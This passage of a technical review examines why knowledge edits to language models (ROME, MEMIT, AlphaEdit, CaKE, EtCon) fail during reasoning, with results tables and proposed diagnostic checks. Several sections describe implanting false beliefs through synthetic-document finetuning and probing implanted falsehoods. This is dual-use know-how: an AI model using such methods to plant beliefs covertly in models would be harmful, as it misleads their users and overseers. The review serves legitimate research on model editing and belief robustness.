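This matches the mathematics scores, which held up for both editors after 10 edits but only for AlphaEdit after 100. The ordinary Llama model declined in nearly the same way with ROME, from 0.971 after 10 edits to 0.274 after 20. A tester can get the same warning more simply by giving the model unrelated reasoning problems after each batch of edits.

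### A reasoning model that sees images

Huang and colleagues found three kinds of failure on Vision-R1. They made one edit at a time and then reset the model.

The first was the loss of the trace format. This table shows how often the edited models' output kept valid tags around the reasoning and the answer, and how often it was garbled or repetitive. LiveEdit edits a model by adding small trained modules to it.

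| Editor | Valid format | Garbled or repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| WISE | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| GRACE | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| LiveEdit | 53.9 | 1.5 |
| IKE | 85.5 | 0.0 |

A model that loses the tags may still be able to reason. After a LoRA edit, more than 80% of the outputs were still readable. WISE did much more harm. IKE changes no weights, yet 14.5% of its outputs also had a faulty format. It is hard to tell how much of this the edits caused without a figure for the unedited model under the same conditions.

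Huang and colleagues suggest that Vision-R1 was trained so strongly to use the tags that small changes to its internal states disrupt them. With fine-tuning and LoRA, the format may be lost for a simpler reason. If these methods train the model to give the new object straight after the question, they also train it to skip the trace. The DeepSeek model's published traces kept the reasoning and answer separate, so not every edited reasoning model loses the format.

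The second failure was that models rejected the edit when the image contradicted it. Huang and colleagues sorted the test cases into normal ones, where the image was compatible with the edit, and conflicts. In one conflict, a film poster read "Apollo 13" while the edit identified the film as *Primary Colors*. In these cases the trace usually described the image, noted the mismatch with the new fact, and then relied on the image instead of the edit.

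Qwen2.5-VL is the best comparison for testing whether reasoning training makes this worse, because Vision-R1 was built from it. The figures below are Grounded Success, which requires a correct answer and a trace that uses the edit to reach it. Each question came with a new photograph of the same subject.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-VL, normal | Qwen2.5-VL, conflict | Vision-R1, normal | Vision-R1, conflict |
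|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.8 | 45.3 | 68.7 | 22.4 |
| LoRA | 92.4 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 43.2 |
| WISE | 49.7 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveEdit | 22.4 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| IKE | 23.7 | 6.1 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE all scored lower on the reasoning model, even without a conflict. The difference is clearest for LoRA, whose score fell by 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 30.2 points on Vision-R1 when the image conflicted with the edit. IKE scored higher on the reasoning model in both columns. Huang and colleagues attribute the rejection of IKE's edits to the ability to reason against them, because an older model, LLaVA-1.5, accepted 92.3% of these edits even when the image disagreed. But Qwen2.5-VL had no special training in reasoning either and accepted only 6.1%, so a model can reject an edit without having learned to write long traces.

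The third failure came from editors whose edits apply too narrowly. On Vision-R1, GRACE scored 0.4% when the question was reworded and 0.2% when the photograph changed. It did about as badly on the other two models. On the text-only DeepSeek model, it scored 31% on the edited questions but only 3% on paraphrases. This weakness comes from GRACE's narrow matching, not from reasoning training.

Some editors did poorly on multi-step questions on every model. With GRACE, IKE and LiveEdit, even in normal cases, at most 0.4% of traces used the edited entity as a step, and more than 91% used what the image showed instead. On LLaVA-1.5, IKE almost always produced the new answer when asked for it directly, so there too, accepting an edit and using it in further reasoning are separate abilities.

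The conflict scores probably overstate how often a text-only model would reject an edit. In the conflict cases, an image of the original subject stays in the input as evidence against the edit while the model writes. A plain text question about the Louvre contains no such evidence, so the model could only get Paris from its weights. The conflict scores are more relevant when the prompt contains text that supports the original fact, such as a retrieved web page or an old document that places the Louvre in Paris. The wording of a question can also support the original fact, as "Herculis" did. For plain text questions, the normal cases are a closer guide, although they still require the model to recognise the subject from a photograph.

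### Larger models and other ways of implanting a fact

He et al. (2025) acknowledged that they tested no model larger than eight billion parameters. Newer work has tested larger reasoning models, but with a different kind of edit. Slocum, Minder et al. (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on tens of thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false fact as true. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering. They report that the implanted beliefs held up as the model thought longer.

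This comparison varies the amount of reasoning in a model while keeping the implanted facts the same, which the ROME and AlphaEdit results do not do. But six facts are a small sample, and two of them blatantly contradicted basic knowledge while the other four were more plausible. Slocum and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit, though only on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every measure. They had split each fact's detailed background story into many single-sentence edits, which is harder than changing one triple.

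In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also used synthetic documents, mainly on Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 models, each on one false fact, and tested them with reasoning on. Their judge read the whole trace and failed any response that named the prompt as the source of the fact. The trained models usually kept the false fact better than models that had it only in the prompt, especially when a question assumed the true fact or a user pushed back. The comparison did not include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

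There appears to be no published test of those three editors on a text-only reasoning model with more than eight billion parameters and its thinking known to be on. There also appears to be no published test of them that compares the same edited reasoning model's answers to the same questions with and without its trace. Anyone who wants to use one of these editors on a larger reasoning model will have to run that comparison on that model.

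## Finding out why the original fact came back

Suppose the Louvre edit holds in direct answers but fails once the model reasons. This has at least five possible explanations, and the right repair depends on which applies. The edit may take effect only weakly with the name the trace uses for the Louvre. Other facts the model still holds may support Paris. Self-checking may give the model repeated chances to return to Paris. On a multi-hop question, the model may look up the city in layers that the edit doesn't reach. Or the new fact may be so implausible that the model rejects it when checking.

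### The trace names the subject differently

ROME makes its change for one key, k\*, which it averages over a few short texts that end in the subject's name. In another context the Louvre produces a somewhat different key, k. Putting k into ROME's formula gives the edited layer's output:

Wk + s(k) × (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

So s(k) is the fraction of the edit that takes effect, and it is 1 for the original key. When it is 0.3, the edit may be too weak to outweigh Paris. The old association can then still determine the answer, because the edit adds a new value on top of it without erasing it.

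In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised version of this similarity in LLaMA-2. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt lowered it from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", usually lowered it to less than 0.4. The edits succeeded less often when the similarity was lower. With ROME, the new object was the model's top answer on 100% of the original prompts, 89.8% of those with the added text and 61.0% of those with a reworded subject. The figures for MEMIT were 99.3%, 92.3% and 73.3%.

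Rewording therefore damaged the edit much more than extra text alone, which had a modest effect. A reasoning trace can add text and reword the subject, since it may call the Louvre "the museum" or "the old palace" several hundred tokens after the question. The extra text in this test was unrelated to the edited fact, so a trace full of French history could do more damage.

The subject alone can also trigger an edit, regardless of the words around it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editors failed on such negated prompts across all four datasets. The edited models also did much worse when asked whether the new fact was true or false. Both weaknesses could matter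 when a model checks its own reasoning. A model that has written "No, the Louvre is not in" might add "Vienna", and later steps would then build on that rejection.

If the original fact came back because of how the trace named the Louvre, the edit should also fail when the model directly answers questions that use the same name.

### Related facts still support the original

The edit does not change what the model knows about the French kings and the Seine, and *ThinkEval*'s Indirect Fact Recovery scores show that models can often still recover the original fact from such facts. In the Eteocles trace, the model moved from one Frankish king to another, which suggests that related knowledge can also displace a new fact during reasoning.

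Work that also changes the related facts offers indirect support. Slocum and colleagues started each implanted fact from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including the fact's background and consequences. After training on documents based on this description, models usually kept the false belief through a four-turn debate with a second model, and often cited details from the description to defend it. AlphaEdit, which made its edits one sentence at a time, often implanted one aspect of the fact but failed to produce a coherent set of beliefs.

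This fits the idea that a new fact lasts longer when related facts are consistent with it, but the two methods differ in many other ways. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on paraphrases of the same description generalised less well than training on diverse documents, so supplying the supporting facts is not enough by itself.

If related facts are the cause, one of them should appear in the trace before Paris does, and the model should then become much more likely to answer Paris. The order alone is weak evidence, because a model that was already going to answer Paris may still list supporting facts first.

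### Self-checking gives the original more chances

If each mention of the Louvre's city has an independent probability p of being "Paris", the probability of at least one "Paris" in n mentions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and ten mentions, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The 65% is the probability that Paris appears at least once in ten mentions, not that the final answer is wrong. If the mentions were independent, the last one would be Paris only 10% of the time. For 65% of final answers to be wrong, the model would have to stick with Paris once it had written it, yet be no more likely to repeat Vienna after writing that. But the model reads both as input. If the first mention is Paris 10% of the time, and a model that has written only "Vienna" so far switches at just 1% of later mentions, the probability that Paris appears in ten mentions is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 18%.

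Edits also differ in how often they fail. If one edit in ten always fails and the other nine never do, the average p is still 0.1, but mentioning a fact ten times is no more likely to produce a failure than mentioning it once.

Slocum and colleagues found that their models behaved more like the second calculation. Once a model settled on the true or the false version early in its trace, it rarely switched, even when the researchers told Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it write up to 1,200 tokens. In one trace about a false baking temperature of 450°F, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

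These facts came from training on thousands of documents, so a ROME or AlphaEdit edit may be easier to undo than they are. The model did stop using the new object in the four DeepSeek traces that Ren and colleagues published, but they chose those traces as examples of failure.

Once "Paris" appears in the text, it may be especially hard to override. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the original answer before the prompt. They found that certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, brought that answer to the point where the model predicts its next word. Switching off these heads in a ROME-edited Llama3-8B lowered the original answer's probability from 57% to 36%.

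Repeated chances to return to the original fact are a weaker explanation for the multi-step failures that Huang and colleagues found with IKE. Even on the two models with no special training in reasoning, 98.8–100% of the outputs followed the picture instead of the edit, so the edit failed almost every time without a long reasoning trace.

If self-checking is the cause, the same edit should fail more often as the trace gets longer.

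### The model looks up the second fact beyond the edit's reach

A model that answers a two-hop question directly must do both lookups within its layers, and the second can start only after the first has produced a result. *CaKE* traced this process in unedited models with prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Early layers compute "France" at the end of the phrase describing the country. Middle layers carry it to the last word of the prompt, where later layers use it to find the currency.

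To test this account, the *CaKE* team replaced the internal representation of France at the last word with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. These swaps produced the expected answer in 85% of cases on Llama3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked only about 55% of the time on either model, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

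The team then looked for the same information in questions that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts. The table shows how often they could detect each item in Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, with the average layer where it first appeared in brackets:

| Information | Right answer | Wrong here, but right on another question with the same intermediate entity | Wrong on every question with that entity |
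|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity, at the end of its description | 63.1% (6.3) | 75.2% (6.0) | 48.7% (8.2) |
| Intermediate entity, at the last word | 67.8% (13.2) | 59.8% (9.8) | 17.7% (21.1) |
| Final answer, at the last word | 56.5% (18.8) | 22.7% (20.7) | 18.3% (18.0) |

For questions in the last column, the intermediate entity rarely reached the last word, and when it did, it arrived late. Copying it there by hand corrected many of these answers. For questions in the middle column, the entity usually reached the last word, but the model often failed to get from it to the final answer. Strengthening the signal worked better for these questions.

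The layer an edit changes therefore matters. ROME and MEMIT change early layers and respond to the subject's name. The question "In which city does the *Mona Lisa* hang?" never mentions the Louvre, and the model reaches the Louvre internally only after those layers. It then looks up the city with unedited weights and gets Paris. WISE edits a later layer, so on the river question, the early layers may already have turned the Louvre into Paris before the edit can act. *CaKE*'s tests support this explanation: ROME did worse when the edited fact came second, and WISE did worse when it came first.

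Other work has found a similar division of labour. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 100 two-hop questions through GPT-2 Large and found that attention heads mainly affecting the intermediate entity tended to sit in earlier layers than those mainly affecting the final answer. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, neurons linked to the intermediate entity activate neurons in other layers that contribute to the answer. All this evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters.

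Writing out the intermediate answer can fix the problem, because once the trace names the Louvre, that name passes through the edited layers from the start. If the model instead goes straight to "The *Mona Lisa* hangs in Paris", it has done both lookups internally, and the edit can fail just as it does in a direct answer. Failures with this cause should therefore be most common where the trace skips a step.

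### The new fact is too implausible

A model that has learned to check its work may reject a claim because it is absurd. Slocum and colleagues classed their facts as events after the model's training data ended, false but believable earlier events, subtle technical errors, or egregious falsehoods. Training on documents implanted most of these facts firmly, but the egregious ones were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

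Implausible facts also differ from true ones in the model's internal states. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained simple classifiers to tell true from false using those states. The classifiers identified most of the false facts but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about believable earlier events. A model might use the same signal when it checks a claim, though this experiment doesn't show that it does.

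If implausibility were the main problem, true updates should hold better than false edits, but the published comparisons are mixed. In direct multi-hop answers from Qwen2.5-7B, *CaKE* found that true updates did better than false ones with all five standard editors that changed or added weights (17.7% against 10.7% with ROME, for example). On Llama3-8B, true updates did much better with LoRA and WISE but worse with ROME (8.4% against 17.6%), MEMIT (3.7% against 11.5%) and AlphaEdit (1.0% against 10.1%). In the earlier *MQuAKE* tests with a reasoning prompt, ROME on GPT-J also did worse on true updates. The true and false sets contain different questions, with different numbers of hops, so none of these gaps shows the effect of plausibility alone.

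Ren and colleagues divided Llama-3.1's errors by how confident the model was in them. AlphaEdit corrected 86% of the high-confidence errors and 75% of the low-confidence ones, so the model's confidence in the original fact did not make it harder to edit, at least in short direct answers.

### Running the checks

The tester starts with an edit that holds when the model answers directly, then samples 20 reasoning traces and counts how often the original answer, Paris, returns. Each check changes one thing and repeats the count. Restating the subject takes the least work because it needs no trace.

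| Check | Result | What it points to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the subject in new wording and ask for a direct answer | Paris returns | Subject wording | Published for ordinary models |
| Start the trace with the new fact | Vienna now holds | Subject wording, or a lookup beyond the edit's reach | Proposal |
| | Paris still returns | Related facts, self-checking or implausibility | |
| Start the trace with the original fact | Paris stays, while a Vienna start holds | The first statement decides, so repeated chances matter little | Related tests published |
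| | Paris stays, and a Vienna start often fails | Self-checking is more likely, because only Paris sticks | |
| Cut the trace at set lengths | Paris is common from the start | Subject wording, or a lookup beyond the edit's reach | Related test published |
| | Paris becomes steadily more common | Self-checking | |
| | Paris jumps after one sentence | Related facts if the sentence recalls one, implausibility if it doubts the claim | |
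| Remove self-checking phrases | Vienna now holds | Self-checking or implausibility | Proposal |
| Swap in a more plausible target | The edit now holds | Implausibility | Related tests published |

For the rewording check, the new name shouldn't contain a clue to Paris. "The Louvre Museum" is safe, but "the palace of the French kings" adds a related fact. Yan and colleagues ran this check on direct answers.

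The tester starts a trace by writing its first sentence and letting the model continue. The unedited model should get the same sentence, because if it also answers "Vienna", the sentence alone may be producing the answer. On the *Mona Lisa* question, the tester can supply only "The *Mona Lisa* hangs in the Louvre". If the edited model then goes back to answering "Vienna", it had probably been looking up the city where the edit had no effect.

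Xie and colleagues ran the closest published test to starting a trace with the original fact, but they put the text before the prompt. On Llama3-8B edited with ROME, the original answer came back in 62% of cases when the added text repeated that answer, 55% when it was a Wikipedia summary of the answer, and 38% when it was a question that named the answer. Their dataset kept only cases that had already shown this weakness, so the rates for ordinary edits should be lower. The model may also have been copying a name it had just read. Starting another set of traces with "The Louvre stands in Prague" tests for this. If the model keeps Prague as its answer as often as it keeps Paris, it is simply following the text in its trace.

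For the cutting check, the tester keeps the first 50, 100 or 200 tokens of a finished trace, closes it and asks for the answer. Slocum and colleagues ran a related test by forcing traces to fixed lengths, but they used facts implanted through documents. To test a suspect sentence, the tester cuts the trace just before and just after it and samples 20 continuations from each point. If Paris follows in 2 of the 20 continuations from before the sentence and 15 of the 20 from after it, the sentence probably matters. If Paris follows in 15 of 20 from both points, the model was already likely to answer Paris before it wrote the sentence.

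A tester can remove self-checks by blocking phrases such as "Wait" and "let me double-check", or by deleting them and letting the model continue from there. The model may still check itself in other words, so the tester has to read the new traces. Blocking neutral phrases in another set of traces shows whether the interference itself changes the answers.

The plausibility check works best with the same subject and several targets. The tester could make three separate edits that move the Louvre to Lyon, Vienna and the Moon, and keep only those for which the model gives the new location when asked directly. The Louvre's links to the Seine and the French kings conflict with both Vienna and the Moon, so a higher failure rate for the Moon points to implausibility. Lyon at least fits the French history, so if it fails less often than Vienna, related facts are probably involved, although Lyon is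 also slightly more plausible. The published comparisons vary the whole fact instead of only the target.

With twenty traces, a tester can detect only large effects. If reversions fell from 15 in 20 to 8 in 20, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. Causes can also combine. For example, a reworded subject may weaken the edit at every mention, so that each self-check is more likely to bring Paris back. Both the rewording check and the cutting check would then be positive, and the tester should repeat them after each repair.

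## Changing the weights so that reasoning uses the new fact

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit target only the words immediately after a short prompt, so a stronger edit of the same kind may not help a model that stops using the new fact halfway through a reasoning trace. Other methods train the model on more text: documents that assume the new fact, an explanation of it, questions that depend on it, or whole traces that use it. They appear below roughly in order of how much reasoning the training text contains.

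### Documents that assume the fact

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic-document training, which requires a large, varied set of generated documents that treat the new fact as true, but no questions or reasoning traces. The facts they implanted in Qwen3-32B held up when the model reasoned for longer, but they compared the method with AlphaEdit only on a non-reasoning model.

This method takes a lot of compute to change one fact. Sutradhar and Roger used a separate model for each fact, so their results don't show how well it would work for hundreds of facts in the same model.

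### Editing in an explanation

Keeping the editor but giving it a different text to write into the model takes much less compute. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with Self-Generated Rationale Editing, or SGR-Edit. The model receives a question, the right answer and a textbook passage, and writes a step-by-step explanation of why the answer is right. An editor such as ROME then uses this explanation as the target instead of the usual bare answer.

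They tested it on MedEditBench, a benchmark they built from multiple-choice medical exam questions. For each model, they kept the questions that it answered wrongly on its own but correctly with the relevant textbook passage in its prompt, so the edits correct real errors. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote new clinical cases based on the same facts, to test generalization, and off-topic questions, to test whether the edited model retained other knowledge. They kept only the cases that the unedited model got wrong and the off-topic questions that it got right.

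One example question was which material dentists use in its pure form. The correct answer is gold, but Llama-3.1-8B answered amalgam before editing. After a MEMIT edit with the bare answer "Gold" as the target, the model reasoned much as before, contradicted itself and answered amalgam again. When the target was the textbook passage, it wavered and returned to its earlier, faulty process of elimination. When the target was the model's own explanation, it wrote that gold resists corrosion and is compatible with the body, and answered "gold".

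SGR-Edit's gains over bare answers were fairly consistent. Averaged over six editors and three scores (edited questions, new cases and retained knowledge), its gain was 7.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3 on Llama-3.2-3B.

A second test is more useful here, because it put the same questions to the edited Llama-3.1-8B with and without written reasoning. These are the percentages of edited questions it answered correctly:

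| Editor | Bare answer as target, direct → reasoning | Own explanation as target, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.8 → 32.7 | 64.2 → 52.8 |
| MEMIT | 44.0 → 28.3 | 56.6 → 52.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.3 → 43.9 | 64.8 → 58.4 |
| LoRA | 29.6 → 46.6 | 61.6 → 66.5 |

Reasoning lowered the first three editors' scores by 16 to 20 points with bare answers and by 5 to 11 points with explanations. On the edited questions, reasoning helped only LoRA, though Chen and colleagues conclude from this test that it makes edits more effective. For the other editors, the average mostly rose because the model did better on new cases and retained more of its other knowledge.

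A model that guesses among the four options will be right 25% of the time, so the scores should be compared with that baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRACE scored 23% on edited questions, 32% on new cases and 69% on retained knowledge, and these figures were the same for all three kinds of target. Its edits therefore probably never took effect on these questions, in which case the figures are the unedited model's scores under the test's own prompt. AlphaEdit's 36.6% on new cases, with explanations on Llama-3.1-8B, is then a modest result.

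SGR-Edit needs only one extra piece of generated text per fact, though longer targets use more GPU memory and make large batches difficult. It doesn't prevent the damage that some editors do. After 50 edits in a row with MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, whichever target the team used. After 100 edits using AlphaEdit with explanations, the model still solved 62.2%, compared with 64.6% before editing. All three models tested were ordinary ones prompted to reason.

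### Questions that need the new fact

An explanation teaches the model why the fact holds, but not how to use it for something else. *CaKE* trains on tasks that do require this, and builds them to match the two ways in which an edit can miss a multi-hop question inside the model's layers. For the Louvre, the training data would contain three kinds of text:

1. Plain statements of the new fact, in several wordings.
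2. Tasks that reach the Louvre indirectly: "The Prado has a red sign, the Uffizi a blue one and the Louvre a green one. The museum with the green sign stands in the city of". The model has to answer "Vienna".
3. Tasks that go on from the new fact: "A travel book covers Vienna on page 6 and Madrid on page 72. On which page is the city where the Louvre stands?" The answer is page 6.

The signs and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training doesn't reveal real facts that the test requires, such as which river runs through Vienna. A language model fills in templates for each type of relation, and LoRA then trains the feed-forward modules on the completed templates for 40 to 60 passes.

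The fairest comparison is with LoRA trained on the plain fact, since *CaKE* uses the same technique with more data. These are the percentages of multi-hop questions answered correctly on the false facts in *MQuAKE*:

| Model | ROME | AlphaEdit | LoRA on the plain fact | *CaKE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 17.6 | 10.1 | 27.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 12.6 | 24.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama3-70B | – | – | 53.2 | 65.4 |

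The extra tasks added 30 points or more on the small models and 12 on the large one. On real changes, the gap on the 70B model was 4 points (94.6% against 90.6%). Larger models may therefore have less need of the extra tasks to connect a fact with other facts they have learned.

Generating all the method's training text for the dataset cost only about $20, and training ran on two GPUs. The method also seems to do little harm to the model's general abilities. Llama3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 63.0%, and its score on school mathematics rose from 75.2% to 76.0%.

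But these results come from ordinary models answering directly. Written reasoning already avoids some of the internal lookups that *CaKE* repairs. It is still unknown how much of the gain remains when a model reasons in writing, and *CaKE* leaves that question for later work.

### Stories, questions and traces

Gao and colleagues combine supporting background with questions that use the fact. Their procedure has four steps:

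1. Google's Gemini 3 writes a short news report in which the fact comes true, with a date, a headline and a reason.
2. The unedited model recalls related facts and writes questions that can't be answered without the new one. After filtering, about 25 to 55 remain for each fact.
3. The unedited model answers these questions with the report in its prompt. In this role it is called the teacher.
4. A copy of the model, the student, learns to give the same responses, usually without seeing the report.

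If c is the report, q a question and r a response, the training minimises

D(p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q))

where p is the teacher's probability, p′ is the student's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The student can bring D down only by storing in its weights what the teacher reads in its prompt.

The team tested the method on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and asked it the same questions with and without a trace. They did the same with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. This corrects the earlier statement that nobody appears to have published such a comparison. One dataset, FictBio, has 38 realistic updates, such as a new head of government with an invented name. The other has 341 false facts from *MQuAKE*, after the team removed the most absurd ones. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer to the edited question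 itself:

| Editor | Realistic updates, direct → reasoning | False facts, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 → 5.3 | 78.0 → 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 → 9.6 | 93.2 → 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 → 17.5 | 97.6 → 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 → 96.5 | 100 → 99.3 |

The first three editors lost most of their edits once the model reasoned. General damage to the model can't explain this, because with reasoning, the model edited by AlphaEdit for the realistic updates still answered 92.1% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, close to the unedited model's 97.0%. Implausibility can't be the main cause either, since the realistic updates did worse than the false facts. However, the team applied all the edits in each dataset together, so single edits might hold better.

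A question about Estonia shows two ways an edit can fail. The edit made Marek Lepp, an invented person, the country's head of state. After AlphaEdit, the reasoning trace ended with Alar Karis, the real president. After fine-tuning, the trace included Lepp but treated him as a former head of state, placing his term in 2016–2021 and making up a successor.

Fine-tuning's high scores are also partly misleading. The fine-tuned model often left its reasoning trace empty and gave the memorised answer immediately, so those questions didn't test whether the edit holds up during reasoning.

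The next table compares training methods by their scores after reasoning. "Several facts" refers to 32 questions that each need two or three of the realistic updates.

| Method | Realistic: multi-hop | Realistic: several facts | False: edited question | False: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 35.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 37.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |
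| Story, direct questions, answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 75.5 | 41.8 |
| Story, direct questions, full traces | 44.4 | 45.8 | 99.4 | 60.8 |
| Story, multi-hop questions, answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 72.3 | 43.6 |
| Story, multi-hop questions, full traces | 89.8 | 58.3 | 97.9 | 83.0 |

For realistic updates, training on answers alone worked best. Multi-hop training questions made little difference on ordinary multi-hop tests (94.4% against 92.0%), so the story and the teacher seem to account for most of the performance there. Training on the teacher's traces gave worse results, and Gao and colleagues found that the student sometimes repeated steps from them that were irrelevant to the question.

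The student needed training on reasoning traces before it would reason with false facts. When trained only on answers, it could recall that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American millionaire, was married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj, but its trace then called this "fictional" and went back to what it had learned before the edit. Training on traces that accept the fact and continue gave the student practice at the point where it would otherwise have rejected the edit.

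The story mattered even more than the traces. When the teacher received only a bare statement of each fact, the student trained on multi-hop traces answered 2.2% of the edited questions about false facts, down from 97.9% with the story. The teacher's traces had included remarks that the user wanted the fact used even though it conflicted with reality, so the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction, which was missing at test time.

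A similar problem can remain even with a story. In one published trace, the student refers to "the provided news", although its prompt contained no news. The answer was right, but the judge that Sutradhar and Roger used would have failed it for citing the prompt as its source. A developer who wants the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge should search the traces for such phrases.

On Qwen3-32B, training took between 0.1 and 0.6 GPU-hours per fact, or roughly 90 GPU-hours for the 341 false facts. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% to 87.1% with traces and to 91.9% without them. The model occasionally applied a new fact where it didn't belong, but its score on a broad knowledge test did not fall.

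### Rewarding whole traces after the edit

The methods so far train on text that the edited model didn't write, so the model never learns what to do after it has written something that points to Paris. Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the model write freely and rewarding the traces that end in a correct answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, do this in two stages. In the first, the unedited model writes a line of reasoning towards the new answer, and the developer overwrites the final answer with the exact new object. The training then changes only five feed-forward layers, and limits how far each token's probability can move. If the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is r, the training maximises

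min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

with ε = 0.6. The "clip" function holds r between 0.4 and 1.6, so once a token has become 1.6 times as probable as before, that edit stops pushing it up. This protects other knowledge, but it is a weak edit. By itself, the first stage made only 3.3% of false facts succeed on Llama-3-8B.

In the second stage, the model writes eight complete traces for each edited question. A program scores each trace, giving 0.7 for the right final answer, 0.15 for an answer without extra material, 0.1 for reasoning that agrees with the answer and 0.05 for the right format. Training then makes traces that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two traces score 1.0 and six score 0.3 because only their final answer is wrong. The average is 0.475, so training weights the two correct traces by +0.525 and the other six by −0.175.

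If all eight traces are equally wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. That is why the edit has to come first, even a weak one. The team confirmed this by adding the second stage to other editors. The model made 1,000 edits in sequence and reasoned before each answer in the test:

| Llama-3-8B on ZsRE | Edits that held before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 | 5.2 |
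| Fine-tuning | 16.6 | 62.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 |

The full method reached 73.5%. On the false facts in CounterFact, its lead over plain AlphaEdit was much smaller (67.1% against 61.0%). Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a broken model. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit's score had fallen to 0% by the end of one sequence, and it was still 0% after reinforcement learning.

The reward has to be designed carefully. Removing its consistency component lowered success on CounterFact from 67.1% to 51.6%. One model trained with a poorly designed reward had been edited to treat the football coach Fernando Santos as a US citizen. Training had attached the new answer to the end of the old reasoning, so its reasoning still ended with the conclusion that he was Portuguese. The model then gave "United States of America" as the answer, followed by a correction to Portugal.

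Li, Wang and colleagues tested EtCon on one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After 1,000 edits, 88.6% held on the edited questions and 53.5% held on paraphrases. The 88.6% is much higher than the 46% AlphaEdit reached after 100 edits on the related Llama model, but the two tests differ in model, judge and number of edits. Li, Wang and colleagues tested no other editor on this model. They reported a locality score of 17.0% after the edits but none from before, so the edits may have lowered it a lot or hardly at all.

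The first stage took about six seconds per edit. The second stage came close to its final reward after about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, though the full training schedule is several times longer. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6% to 30.2%. Extending the sequence to 3,000 edits lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 58.2%.

### Correcting the model's own traces token by token

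CODE, a method by Li and colleagues (not the EtCon team), gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for a whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. It starts from a story about how the fact changed, such as engineers dismantling the Eiffel Tower and moving it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. As in the work by Gao and colleagues, the teacher is the unedited model with the story in its prompt.

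First, the teacher generates several traces for each question. For each trace, CODE computes the average log-probability per token that the unedited model assigns to the new answer given that trace. It keeps the trace with the highest value and fine-tunes the student on it. This brings the student close enough to the teacher for the second step to work.

The student then writes its own traces without the story. At each token, the training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student has written "But the Louvre was a palace of the French kings", the teacher, whose prompt contains a story about the move, might give a high probability to "until the collection went to Vienna". The student can then learn to recover from its own wrong turn, which it could not learn from the teacher's finished traces.

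To show why the story is needed, the team made an unedited Qwen2.5-7B begin its answer with the false fact. The model then contradicted that fact in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when its prompt included the story. Giving a reason for the change therefore makes the model far less likely to contradict the new fact. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that inserting an isolated fact conflicts with the rest of the model's knowledge however good the editor is. The experiment doesn't prove this, because an unedited model can be expected to correct a false statement. Models edited with AlphaEdit contradicted themselves in only about 30% of cases on the hardest combination of questions.

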